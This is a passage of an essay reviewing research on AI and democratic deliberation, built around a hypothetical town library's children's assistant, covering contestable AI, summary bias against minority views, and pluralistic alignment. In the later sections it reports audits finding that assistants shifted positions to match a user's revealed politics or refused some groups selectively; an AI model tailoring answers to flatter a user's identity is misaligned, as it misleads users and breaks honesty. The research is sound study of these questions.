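In a pilot, the coders often disagreed about whether a change of position was principled. Vishwarupe and colleagues then required them to support that judgment with a word-for-word quotation from the reply, and to count doubtful cases as capitulation. Agreement improved, but the researchers still ask whose idea of a good reason the score reflects. They work in computer science and philosophy at a university in the Global North, and they admit that their rules suit people who argue from written evidence. The rules may disadvantage oral, Indigenous and experiential traditions. If the father cites what his grandmother taught him and the assistant changes its answer, coders may disagree about whether it responded to a new consideration or capitulated.

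Vishwarupe and colleagues outline three ways to deal with differences in judges' standards. Researchers could report the range of the judges' scores, calculate separate scores under openly stated standards, or choose judges whose standards match those of the people who will use the system. The last method has a drawback in the town, because the congregation would influence the score only in proportion to its numbers. They leave the question unresolved.

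The score also depends on separating reasons from pressure, which suits Habermas better than Mouffe, who thinks power affects what people accept as a reason. A model that always scored 1 would be a good partner for deliberation but not an adversary, because it has no position of its own to win support for, and a user who out-argued it would change that one conversation but not the library's instructions.

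Some of the paper's practical proposals would still help people who want to contest those instructions. An interface could show the model's earlier position next to its new one and label whether the change came from new evidence or the user's preference. Librarians reviewing the assistant's conversations could then see where it had changed its position to suit the user. But the researchers warn against training a model directly to get a high score, since it might learn to add "some say this, others say that" to every answer, even when no one held the other view.

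### Opponents that a designer can switch off

Designers could also use AI-generated disagreement while they are still planning a system. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) gave novice designers an agent that voices the objections of people their design might affect. The researchers made the agent deliberately blunt, drawing on DiSalvo's adversarial design and on consultations with six professionals experienced in public projects.

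The researchers asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. Everyone first worked alone for 20 to 30 minutes. For the next 15 minutes, one group reviewed their own proposals without help, and another worked through written prompts about conflicts between stakeholders. For each student in the third group, the agent placed four notes on a digital whiteboard. Each note named a stakeholder and made an objection to that student's proposal. The students marked which objections were useful and where they wanted more or less pressure, and the agent then wrote four more. Finally, all the students revised their designs.

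Students who used the agent edited 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 1.6 for those with written prompts and 0.5 for those who reflected without help. One student who used the agent had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel the city didn't value their efforts, so the student decided to add the residents' names to the existing report instead. Another deleted two features that gave priority to the most active users after the agent warned that the site could become a popularity contest.

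The written prompts did nearly as well on several measures. When asked how much they had reconsidered what makes a design effective, both groups that considered conflict gave ratings of about 5.5 out of 7, against 4 for the group without help. Only the agent group scored significantly higher than the group without help on a separate question about whether the activity had changed their design thinking. The difference in new ideas between the agent group and the group with written prompts was not statistically significant, and the deletions came to four against three, though Han and Martelaro's summary says the agent group generated and discarded more ideas. Much of the benefit seems to come from thinking about conflict, which takes little more than a page of questions to prompt.

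The students also used their control over the agent to protect their favorite ideas. Eleven of the 15 marked ideas on which they wanted no further objections. Some wanted to use AI or a chatbot and thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and one student ruled out objections to the principle "prioritize efficiency". Residents might well want to argue about these choices, and a designer could not stop their objections by moving a note on a whiteboard, as the students could with the agent.

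The agent also made up its stakeholders' objections. One student found some of them stereotypical but said "there will definitely be people like this". No resident could correct the agent or complain if a student ignored it. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested", and Han and Martelaro warn that synthetic objections can't replace contact with the public. A librarian could reasonably use such an agent to find weak points in draft instructions before the residents' meeting. It might even point out the danger to a gay twelve-year-old whose parents would throw him out. But if it misrepresented what the congregation believed, the librarian might not find out until the families arrived.

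### Juries and appeals

The students could ignore the agent, and Shaw's participants could choose whichever Jesus they liked. But a website that moderates comments has to make one decision for everyone, because each comment either stays up or comes down. Gordon and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in *Jury Learning* (2022). Developers train the software to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment, instead of training it on the majority's ratings. Whoever runs the system decides how many jury seats each group gets, and the jurors' predicted votes determine the result.

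This makes explicit a choice that majority labels hide. To judge a reply to the twelve-year-old, the library could set up a jury of six people who have worked with gay teenagers and six from the congregation, then see how the verdict changed with a different mix. But the jurors would be statistical predictions, so they couldn't persuade each other or object to the question. The library would also choose the jury. The method still aggregates opinions, though with openly chosen weights, and the losing side has no way to reopen the result.

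Contestable AI adds a right of appeal. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for systems that people can challenge both during development and after the systems start making decisions. It is mainly concerned with automated decisions that seriously affect people. *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (Alfrink, 2023) gives the example of scan cars, which drive around Dutch cities such as Amsterdam and Rotterdam and monitor public space with cameras and AI.

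Someone who wants to challenge such a decision needs to know how the system reached it and why its operators consider it justified. Alfrink and colleagues also want a human reviewer who has more information than the system provided and the authority to overrule it. The challenger should be able to put their case to the reviewer and get a reply, and a successful challenge should lead to a reversal, a new decision or compensation. Because appeals can put a heavy burden on individuals, others should be able to act for them. Publishing appeals would help people find others with the same complaint, which matters when a system harms a whole group.

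An appeal of this kind usually corrects one decision without changing the rule behind it, whereas Mouffe's adversaries fight over the rule itself. Alfrink and colleagues also recommend an "agonistic" approach to development, in which people affected by a system argue with its developers about the values it embodies. The argument has to continue, because a single consultation can easily become a show of participation, and the parties treat any resolution as provisional.

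*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) draws directly on Mouffe. It describes public AI as an "Agonistic Arena" whose design should be revisable and reversible. The researchers tested the idea in five workshops with 18 practitioners, who produced ten concept designs. Some of the thinking in the workshops followed two competing metaphors, which the researchers call the Black Box and the Sovereign. The designs are early sketches, so they can't show whether people who lose a dispute over a working system ever manage to change its rules.

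Even so, contestable AI comes closest to agonism in Mouffe's sense, because it gives people who lose a decision a way to change the result and, at least in principle, the rule behind it. It also has a more deliberative side. According to one work that Alfrink and colleagues draw on, contesting a decision requires an "articulate act of defense", with arguments on both sides. This will be easier for people who argue well in writing, which is one of the difficulties Kraff identified in agonistic design.

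Unlike a parking fine, which a city can refund on appeal, an AI system's answer can't be taken back once a seven-year-old has read it, so any remedy would have to change the instructions for the next child. If the library grouped complaints by subject, it might notice that the same phrase about heaven had upset a dozen families, which it could easily miss if it handled each complaint separately. Some people will never complain, however. If the assistant sends the twelve-year-old to his parents, he can't appeal without revealing what he asked. A librarian could appeal for him without giving his name, provided the procedure allows complaints from people who weren't directly affected.

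The procedure would also need to cover whether to use AI at all. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that participation without the power to set the agenda isn't democratic, and cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects in which only ten involved stakeholders in deciding what the system was for and only three involved them throughout. Gautam wants participants to consider solutions without AI every time, because even a critical redesign of an AI system can make the technology seem inevitable. Mouffe would call this hegemony. In the town, the obvious alternative is a librarian at a desk in the children's room. If residents can appeal only the assistant's answers and instructions, the mother who asked whether the children's room needs an assistant still has nowhere to take her objection.

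## Whether seeking agreement silences minorities or protects the convener

Suppose the library let the mother take her objection to a meeting that could remove the assistant from the children's room, where she might be the only person who wanted it removed. Agonists would expect the others, in seeking agreement, to wear her down and then publish a statement that doesn't mention her. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued similarly in 1980 that when people disagree deeply, efforts to reach consensus can silence the weaker side, which may do better under openly adversarial rules. Deliberative democrats reply that in an open contest the mother would lose to whoever talked longest or brought the most friends.

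Agonists add that agreement is useful to whoever called the meeting, here the library, which can then present its own policy as what everybody wanted. Researchers have tested parts of these arguments, mostly in small groups with no AI involved.

### One woman and four men

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested how a group's voting rule affects who speaks. They put 470 students and local residents at two US sites into 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women. Before earning money on a task, each group had to decide how to share it. Members could let everyone keep what they earned, split it all equally, or guarantee a minimum, and the researchers asked them to choose the principle that would be most just for society as well as for the group. A dice roll determined whether a group decided by majority or had to be unanimous.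 The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long each one spoke.

In a group of five, an equal share is 20 percent of the talk.

| Women in the group | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, majority rule | Average man, unanimity | Average woman, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
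| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A woman alone with four men spoke for 13 percent of the time under majority rule and almost 18 percent under unanimity. Afterwards, the members privately named the most influential person in their group. Where men outnumbered women, a woman came first or tied for first in 13 percent of the majority-rule groups and 25 percent of the unanimity-rule groups. No woman who was alone in a majority-rule group came first. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, add that the balance of interruptions went against outnumbered women under majority rule, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential.

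Karpowitz and colleagues think a group's decision rule changes what members expect of each other. When a decision needs every vote, members expect to hear from everyone, while majority rule suggests that the group may leave some of them out. This is a problem for agonists, because outnumbered people were heard more under unanimity, the strictest form of consensus.

But unanimity mostly helped women who were the only woman in their group. With two women, it raised the average woman's share of the talk by only one percentage point. Under unanimity, the average woman's share stayed between 17 and 18 percent however many women there were, while the average man's share rose as the number of men fell. A man alone with four women took 29 percent of the talk, compared with 18 percent under majority rule. The rule helped whoever was outnumbered, and outnumbered men spoke well beyond an equal share.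 If the same is true of other people who are used to being listened to, a unanimity rule would also help a company engineer meeting with four residents.

The researchers recruited only white people, gave the groups no moderator, and measured who spoke and who seemed influential, not whose principle won. They acknowledge that unanimity may also pressure a minority to go along in the end. The mother might therefore speak for longer and still sign something she doesn't believe, so that form of Mansbridge's worry remains.

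The effect probably also depends on the lone woman having a real veto, since the group could not decide without her vote. AI systems that look for broad agreement don't give anyone that power. The Habermas Machine gave critics extra weight but no veto, and the process behind Anthropic's public constitution dropped divisive statements. The experiment is better evidence about unanimity among five people in a room than about either of these processes.

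### Choosing a pilot

Silencing a minority can harm everyone else if the minority knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", problems in which each group member has part of the information and nobody can find the best answer alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used one to test whether groups decide better when their members disagree beforehand.

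Groups of three students acted as an airline committee choosing one of four pilots. In the full set of facts, candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers told every student all of C's bad points and all of the other candidates' good points, but divided the remaining facts among the students. So each student saw three good points and three bad ones for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. The students chose a candidate privately, and the researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

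| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had every fact from the start chose C, so the problem wasn't hard in itself. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the facts. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54 percent, and one of them chose by comparing preferences, without mentioning any facts. The success rate did not depend on whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three wanted different candidates.

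Something similar could happen at the library. A school nurse might know that several of the children who use the terminals have recently lost a parent, and a librarian might know that most of the hard questions come after five, when the children's room has no staff. If everyone arrives in favor of the referral, both facts may go unmentioned.

Agonists can fairly cite this result, because a dissenter improved the group's chances even when the dissenter was wrong. However, every group had to reach a unanimous decision. The students disagreed, talked it through and settled on one candidate, which is close to what deliberative democrats recommend. The groups did badly when they agreed at the start. The experiment is therefore a good argument for inviting the congregation to the meeting, but it provides no evidence on whether the policy should stay open afterwards.

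The evidence is also mixed. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus, who devised this kind of experiment, tried to create conflict within groups and found no benefit. Only 12 percent of the groups that were supposed to disagree found the best answer, compared with 24 percent of the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the earlier method didn't reliably produce disagreement. But their own experiment used a problem with a correct answer. The town can learn when children ask about heaven by pooling facts, but those facts won't determine what the assistant should say.

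### How much disagreement people will sit through

Esterling, Fung and Lee (2015), in *How Much Disagreement is Good for Democratic Deliberation*, studied an event at which more than 2,000 Californians discussed health care reform at tables of about ten. Few people were unhappy with the event, even at the most divided tables. This matters because people who found disagreement unbearable would stop coming to meetings. The organizers seated people roughly in order of arrival, so some tables happened to be more divided than others. People were most satisfied at tables with moderate ideological differences, and less so where everyone thought alike or the differences were very large. Those with extreme views reacted to disagreement much as moderates did.

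The preference for a moderate amount of disagreement may not be general. Three experiments in Finland, with more than 500 people in total, tested for the same pattern without finding it. People in more divided groups were slightly less satisfied when the topic was nuclear power, but the level of disagreement made no clear difference to satisfaction when the topic was immigration or the status of the Swedish language.

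The nuclear power experiment also compared seeking agreement with voting. Half of the groups tried to write a statement that all their members could accept, and were told to record the numbers on each side if they couldn't. The other half held a secret ballot. Both sets of groups were about equally satisfied. There were only 12 groups, and satisfaction is a poor measure of whether anyone was silenced, since a person who gives in to keep the peace may still be satisfied. Still, neither method seems to have driven people away, so a town that fears a divided meeting has little reason to exclude the congregation.

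### What favors the loud

Deliberative democrats, in turn, criticize open contest. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that town halls and public hearings favor people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking over working parents, shift workers and people who aren't fluent in the language. Online, a few very active accounts can dominate a discussion without posting limits, and platforms that earn money from attention have a reason to promote whatever makes people angry. Enríquez and colleagues recommend limiting how often people post and asking them to respond to others' views before adding their own.

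This objection to agonism partly fails, because Mouffe's theory doesn't require a comment section without rules. A town could ration speaking time as easily at a meeting between declared opponents as at one meant to reach agreement. The experiment on speaking time is better evidence for the objection. Majority rule is the closest thing in these studies to a contest that one side wins, and under it a woman alone with four men got the smallest share of the talk of anyone in any group.

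The complaint about organized groups is weaker, because organization is often all a weak group has, as the Scandinavian unions and the Herrgård women in Malmö understood. Karpowitz and colleagues also found that women spoke longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. That supports letting a weaker party meet separately first, as the environmental justice activists in California did. It would be unfair to tell the congregation's families to come to the library as individuals while the company sends a team that has already agreed on its position.

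### Minority views in machine summaries

When thousands of people comment, nobody in charge will read every comment, and officials increasingly ask a language model for a summary. The summary can leave out a view even if nobody is trying to reach agreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. The researchers also asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate a summary, then trained a small model on those ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented a given opinion.

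To look more closely at minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07, so being in the minority could matter about as much as the choice of model.

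The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The models underrepresented these too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gaps almost vanished, so group size alone doesn't explain them.

Few people both felt alone in their opinion and made unusual arguments. Many who felt alone had written something quite common, often hesitantly, and those with the strangest arguments usually didn't think of themselves as unusual. A library that wanted to protect minority views would need to look for both groups. If it only asked people whether they felt outnumbered, it would miss the resident who has an original objection but assumes everybody has thought of it.

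The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. The 18 models are also more than a year old. But small losses matter more when a system summarizes summaries, as in the plan to scale up the Habermas Machine from tables to clusters.

Speaking order can also matter, although the evidence is mixed. The study of 18 models found no meaningful effect from shuffling the opinions, but *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that every model it tested except GPT-5 treated speakers differently according to when they spoke in a debate. Claude models were more accurate about early speakers, while two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored those at the end. Speakers in the middle tended to do worst. Changing the prompt didn't significantly help. The results may conflict because one study used separate opinions and the other used a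 running debate.

None of this favors agonism over agreement, because a model that summarizes a disagreement can leave out the same views as one that looks for common ground. In either case, whoever runs the process can remedy this with fairly little effort by keeping the original comments, letting people check how the summary describes them, and having the dissenters write their own section, as judges do when they disagree with a court's ruling.

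### Who has the last word

Everyone can have a fair chance to speak about a decision that somebody else has already made. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power to decide or acting on what they say. This is an old concern in participatory design, and critics of AI projects have taken it up. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, cites Sloane, Birhane and their colleagues, among others, who warn that participation becomes tokenistic when organizers consult communities only after making the core decisions.

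The town's residents could only choose among three policies for an assistant the library had already decided to have. If a parent complains later, the director can reply that 88 of 100 residents approved the answer. The reply is true, but it makes the residents responsible for a situation they mostly didn't create.

Mushkani distinguishes two things an AI developer might mean by pluralism. A system can produce answers that suit different people, or those people can have power over how it works, including which categories it uses, how it combines their judgments, and when anyone may revise it. A developer can provide the first without the second. In one of Mushkani's examples, 30 community organizations spent two years helping to train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria,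 such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on these criteria 37,710 times, and the developers turned the comparisons into training data by majority vote.

People usually preferred the resulting model's pictures to the original's, so the participants did gain something. But many comparisons in the evaluation still ended in a neutral verdict. This might mean that the picture didn't show enough, that its advantages and drawbacks balanced, or that the person rejected the choice. Training on pairs has no good way to use such an answer. Mushkani accepts simplification, which every AI system needs, if the developer limits what the system is for, explains the simplification, keeps a record of dissent, and lets the people affected appeal or ask for changes.

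Mushkani draws here on Habermas's account of how money and administrative power take over parts of life that people should govern by talking to each other. So deliberative democrats can object to participation without power as strongly as agonists do.

### Whether an agonistic process escapes the charge

Agonists might say their approach is safer because it puts the conflict on record. The director can't easily claim that the town agreed if the library has published the objections of the twelve residents who voted against the policy. This is an advantage, but a recent experiment suggests that visible disagreement can also protect a convener.

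In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied "losers' consent", the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept a decision as fair. In interviews of about 45 minutes, an AI asked people about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic workers. Without trying to find common ground, the researchers then built a display that placed each person along a line by their predicted support for a proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Users had to open the profiles of three people with different positions and could hear them describe their experiences in their own voices.

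In a randomized experiment, 181 online workers encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, and some of them used the display. Those who used it considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more, and thought better of the people they disagreed with. The display didn't consistently make them more willing to talk to those people, and it sometimes drew attention to how divided everyone was.

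Fulay and colleagues present this as good news, and in a fair process it would be, because losers who understand the winners are less likely to feel cheated. But the display gave nobody more influence over the decisions, and a company that had already made up its mind could use it to make critics more accepting. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, and a congregation that has been fighting the library for a year may be harder to win over. Even so, a convener doesn't need a consensus to look legitimate, since letting people hear each other disagree may be enough.

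The agonistic projects support the same conclusion. Powerful participants could leave the Malmö workshops and still get their incubator, and Sivakumar reports no change in the California agency's models. In contrast, the American kidney committee sought a compromise, yet it gave way to older patients, who had civil rights law on their side. The losing side's power over the convener seems to have mattered more than whether the process aimed at agreement.

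Mushkani cites Ovadya and colleagues, who distinguish democratic processes that only advise from those that can bind the organization, start a new decision, or change the rules under which it makes decisions. This distinction helps specify what people would need. The library could promise to adopt whatever instructions the residents chose, within the company's hard rules. It could also let fifty residents force a review, and let the meeting add a fourth option to the ballot, such as having no assistant. Each of these would limit the director's power under either approach. An agonist has a particular reason to insist that the meeting be able to add options, since Mouffe thinks whoever draws up the options has already exercised power.

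A convener can have good reasons to keep the final say. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that some fields need technical oversight and that someone must be legally accountable. A library can't let residents vote to give children dangerous medical advice, but it can announce before the meeting which questions are open and later explain in writing why it rejected a proposal. A convener can honestly ask people for advice, provided they know they are only giving advice.

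### A trial in 120 libraries

None of these experiments compared a search for agreement with an agonistic process that let the losers challenge the decision later. For now, good evidence supports the deliberative democrats' view that a real veto gets an outnumbered person heard, and the agonists' view that a group which agrees too early ignores what its members know. The agonists' claim about power is partly right, but it also applies to the events they run themselves.

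A direct test would need a decision that people care about and somebody with an interest in the result. Suppose 120 towns were about to put an AI assistant in their libraries. In half of them, residents would look for a policy that nobody present would block. In the other half, organized sides would argue and vote, and the losers could publish their objections and force a new vote after six months. Within each half, a coin toss would decide whether the library had to adopt the result or could treat it as advice. The test would need many towns because each group counts as one observation, however many people are in it. Karpowitz and colleagues called their statistical power somewhat limited even with 94 groups.

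Before anyone met, each library's director would write down their preferred policy and give it to the researchers in a sealed envelope. Residents would record their views privately. The researchers could then see how close the adopted policy came to the director's, and how many views held by only a few residents had reached the final text. A year later, the researchers would ask those whose views had lost out whether they accepted the policy, and check whether anyone had managed to change it.

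If policies ended up closer to the director's own when residents sought agreement than when they didn't, the agonists would be right that agreement protects the convener. If the distance from the director's policy depended mainly on whether the library had to adopt the result, residents should worry less about the style of the meeting and more about getting a written promise of adoption. The trial could include only libraries willing to let a coin toss decide whether they had to adopt the result, so it would probably underestimate how hard directors at other libraries would try to get their way.

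## Whether an AI system can leave a dispute open

In half of those 120 towns, the losers could force a new vote after six months, but the assistant would go on answering children until then. Agonists want to keep disputes open, and a workshop can do that by ending without a decision. Deliberative democrats reply that somebody has to decide eventually, and that people should at least reason about the decision together first. AI systems seem to strengthen the deliberative democrats' case, because an assistant has only seconds to reply to the seven-year-old who asks whether her grandfather is in heaven.

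### Why there is always a default

If the residents can't agree and the library writes no instructions, the girl still gets a reply, based on the developer's default. If the developer has no rule on the subject either, the reply depends on tendencies the model learned in training.

Refusing to answer is still a choice, and is close to referring the person to someone else. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that inaction favors whichever side is already stronger. They also warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Changing the subject can favor a side too. Someone who asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and is told that schools currently get 30 percent, may take the figure as a recommendation. But Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. On that view, answering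 a question about heaven with "ask your mother" takes less of a side than answering "there is no heaven."

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking a question. A reply that took no position counted as a refusal. On abortion, OpenAI's system took whichever position matched the user's politics, while Google's refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else. All six systems went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to take sides. The developers may not have intended all of these patterns, since they can come from training as well as from written rules.

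If the town removed the assistant, there would be no replies to argue about, but that too would be a decision, in favor of the mother who never wanted an assistant in the children's room.

### Losing a vote and losing to an algorithm

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Wichers considers this a basic conflict between AI and democracy. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. On this view, democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". Opposition rights and judicial review let the losers keep their political standing and try again. An AI system, by contrast, "must optimize for something", and whatever its designers choose favors some values over others. The people who lose by that choice have no such standing. Publishing the code would let them read it but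 wouldn't give them the power to change it. Wichers concludes that better training can't solve the problem.

She is right that training can't give anyone a right of appeal. But democracies impose single answers too. A parliament sets one rate of income tax, and people who voted against it still have to pay. They keep their standing because there will be another election, not because of anything in the tax itself. An assistant's default could work the same way if the people who lost the argument could get it changed.

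Wichers's own favorable example supports this. Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used a chatbot to explain its proposals in the 2026 lower house election. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Its published source code contained a list of blocked terms, and it ran on Claude, whose limits Anthropic had set. So other people had settled some questions before any voter used it. Wichers still regards the chatbot as mostly democratic, because the party had to decide what to do with the suggestions and defend its choices in elections. She values the party's accountability to voters here, which a library could also have.

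A default therefore settles a dispute until the next revision, provided that the losers can bring one about. Mouffe, who sees compromises as temporary respites, could accept a default on those terms. But a developer can change a model's behavior without giving the losers of a local dispute any say. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Model Spec on August 18, partly to clarify what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. A library renting the model could have found that its assistant treated twelve-year-olds differently, although nobody in town had asked for a change. Timoneda found a larger shift between two versions of xAI's Grok. The newer one stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

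A default can also become harder to challenge the longer it lasts. OpenAI acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful". Children who have heard one kind of answer for ten years may grow up thinking it is the only sensible one, which is what Mouffe means by hegemony. Revising the default also comes too late for a child whom a reply has already hurt.

### Showing several views

Researchers on pluralistic alignment have tried to avoid imposing a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. One is "Overton pluralism", in which the model's reply includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas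 the public finds acceptable at a given time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping things as they are. This helps a resident make up her mind, but the council still has to decide whether to close more streets to cars.

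Models have done worse at this than one might expect. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their views on issues such as gun control and had them rate replies from eight models. The researchers sorted participants into opinion groups, much as Polis does, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the reply at least 4 out of 5, on average, for how well it represented them. A reply's score was the share of views it covered. On gun control, where they found six views, a reply that covered two would score 0.33, even if two-thirds of participants held those two. The average model scored 0.39. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69.

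Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training can teach even a small model to present several views. But covering more views may not make a model look fair. Across seven of the models, those that covered more views tended to seem more politically slanted to other raters (a correlation of −0.41), though with so few models this could be chance. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models present a narrower range of views once a user has revealed a belief. If the girl at the library mentions that her mother says Grandpa is in heaven, she may hear less about what other families think, which her mother would probably welcome.

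Showing several views works best when the dispute is about what to believe and the reader can weigh the alternatives. A student writing an essay on the afterlife would benefit, but a grieving seven-year-old probably wouldn't. A list of views also isn't neutral, because the congregation objects to having its faith presented as one option among several. When the twelve-year-old asks whether it is a sin to like other boys, a complete list of answers would include "yes". Some residents think he should never read that on a library screen, even with another view beneath it.

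### Letting people choose their own answers

A model is "steerably pluralistic" if it can faithfully adopt a value or perspective that someone specifies. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a user asks for advice on car-free streets and wants it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. At the library, preferences attached to children's cards would settle much of the dispute over how to answer questions about where babies come from.

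Someone still has to decide which preferences the assistant will accept. Sorensen and colleagues would rule out hate speech, for example, and warn that a broad label can produce a stereotype. A setting labeled "religious family" might give the congregation's children a version of their faith that none of their parents recognizes. Models may also be unable to adopt some perspectives. *POW* (2025), an audit of political range, found that most models would not or could not argue for some positions, including economically right-wing liberal ones.

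Critics of personalization say that if everyone's assistant behaves differently, nobody can hold developers to a shared standard. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) replies that developers can personalize style and emphasis while keeping accuracy, safety and ethical behavior the same for everyone. That works as long as people agree on what counts as ethical behavior. In the library's hardest case, the two sides disagree about whether sending the boy to his parents is a matter of emphasis or of safety.

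Many people also never change a setting, so the library's default would still apply to many children whose parents had no strong opinion, or had one but never filled in the form. *Environmental (in)considerations in the Design of Smartphone Settings* (2025) suggests that too many options can overwhelm people, and proposes letting groups vote on the defaults.

Separate settings stop working when one person's choice affects someone else. Some effects are too small to matter, as when a nine-year-old tells her friends what she has read, which she might also do with a library book. But a mother who chooses a setting that sends her all of her son's questions about sexuality is choosing for him too, and he may have asked a machine because he is afraid to ask her.

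### Matching the spread of opinion

Under "distributional pluralism", a model gives each answer as often as some population would. If half the people in a city want more car-free streets, the model should give that answer half the time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this for simulating populations or trying out surveys, but not where a model's behavior needs tight control.

An assistant that answered in proportion to the first choices of the library's 100 residents would give 40 percent of children a full answer, 35 percent a referral and 25 percent a short answer, whatever their own families wanted. One could defend this as a fair lottery, since the minority gets its share of the replies, but each child gets only one result, and two sisters who asked the same question might get different replies.

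An assistant can also match the town's overall preferences while getting each group's preferences backward. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size. Suppose that 80 percent of secular families and 20 percent of religious families want full answers, which makes 50 percent overall. An assistant that gave full answers to 20 percent of the secular families' children and 80 percent of the religious families' children would also average 50 percent.

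The town would also have to choose which population to match, such as its library users, all its residents or the whole country. And if most people hold a harmful view, most of the model's answers will express it. A distribution is more useful to the librarians than to the children, because the librarians could use it to see how divided the town is before they draft anything.

### Many local assistants

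If one assistant can't suit everybody, different communities could run their own. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green propose this under the name Civic AI. Their *6-Pack of Care* argues for many small systems, each of which a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call such a system a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. They see these systems as a complement to aligning the most powerful models, and admit that a system being local doesn't prove that the community controls it.

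The expiry date is the most useful part of the proposal for this dispute. Civic AI gives the example of a flood-relief bot licensed for six weeks. It can't take on new tasks without fresh authority and local consent. If it meets a housing problem that crosses a boundary, it passes the case to a regional system and records why. In the sixth week it hands its maps and records to the housing office and shuts down. People who want to keep such a system have to argue for renewing it, whereas normally its critics have to argue for ending it.

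In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang proposes handling conflict between local systems through "federation" (shared rules for dealing with each other) and "subsidiarity" (a higher level steps in only when the local one can't solve a problem). Tang adds that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no single Kami could dominate a whole person. That is reassuring for an adult who can turn to another community. But the twelve-year-old belongs to his family's congregation, his school and his town, which might each give him a different answer, and the dispute is about which of them should answer him.

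Local control also leaves the minority within each community no better off. It could even make things worse, because a family that disagrees with its neighbors may have more allies in the country as a whole than in its own town. Under subsidiarity the family could ask a higher level to step in, but it would have to show that the town couldn't fix the problem, and the town's majority might not agree that there is one.

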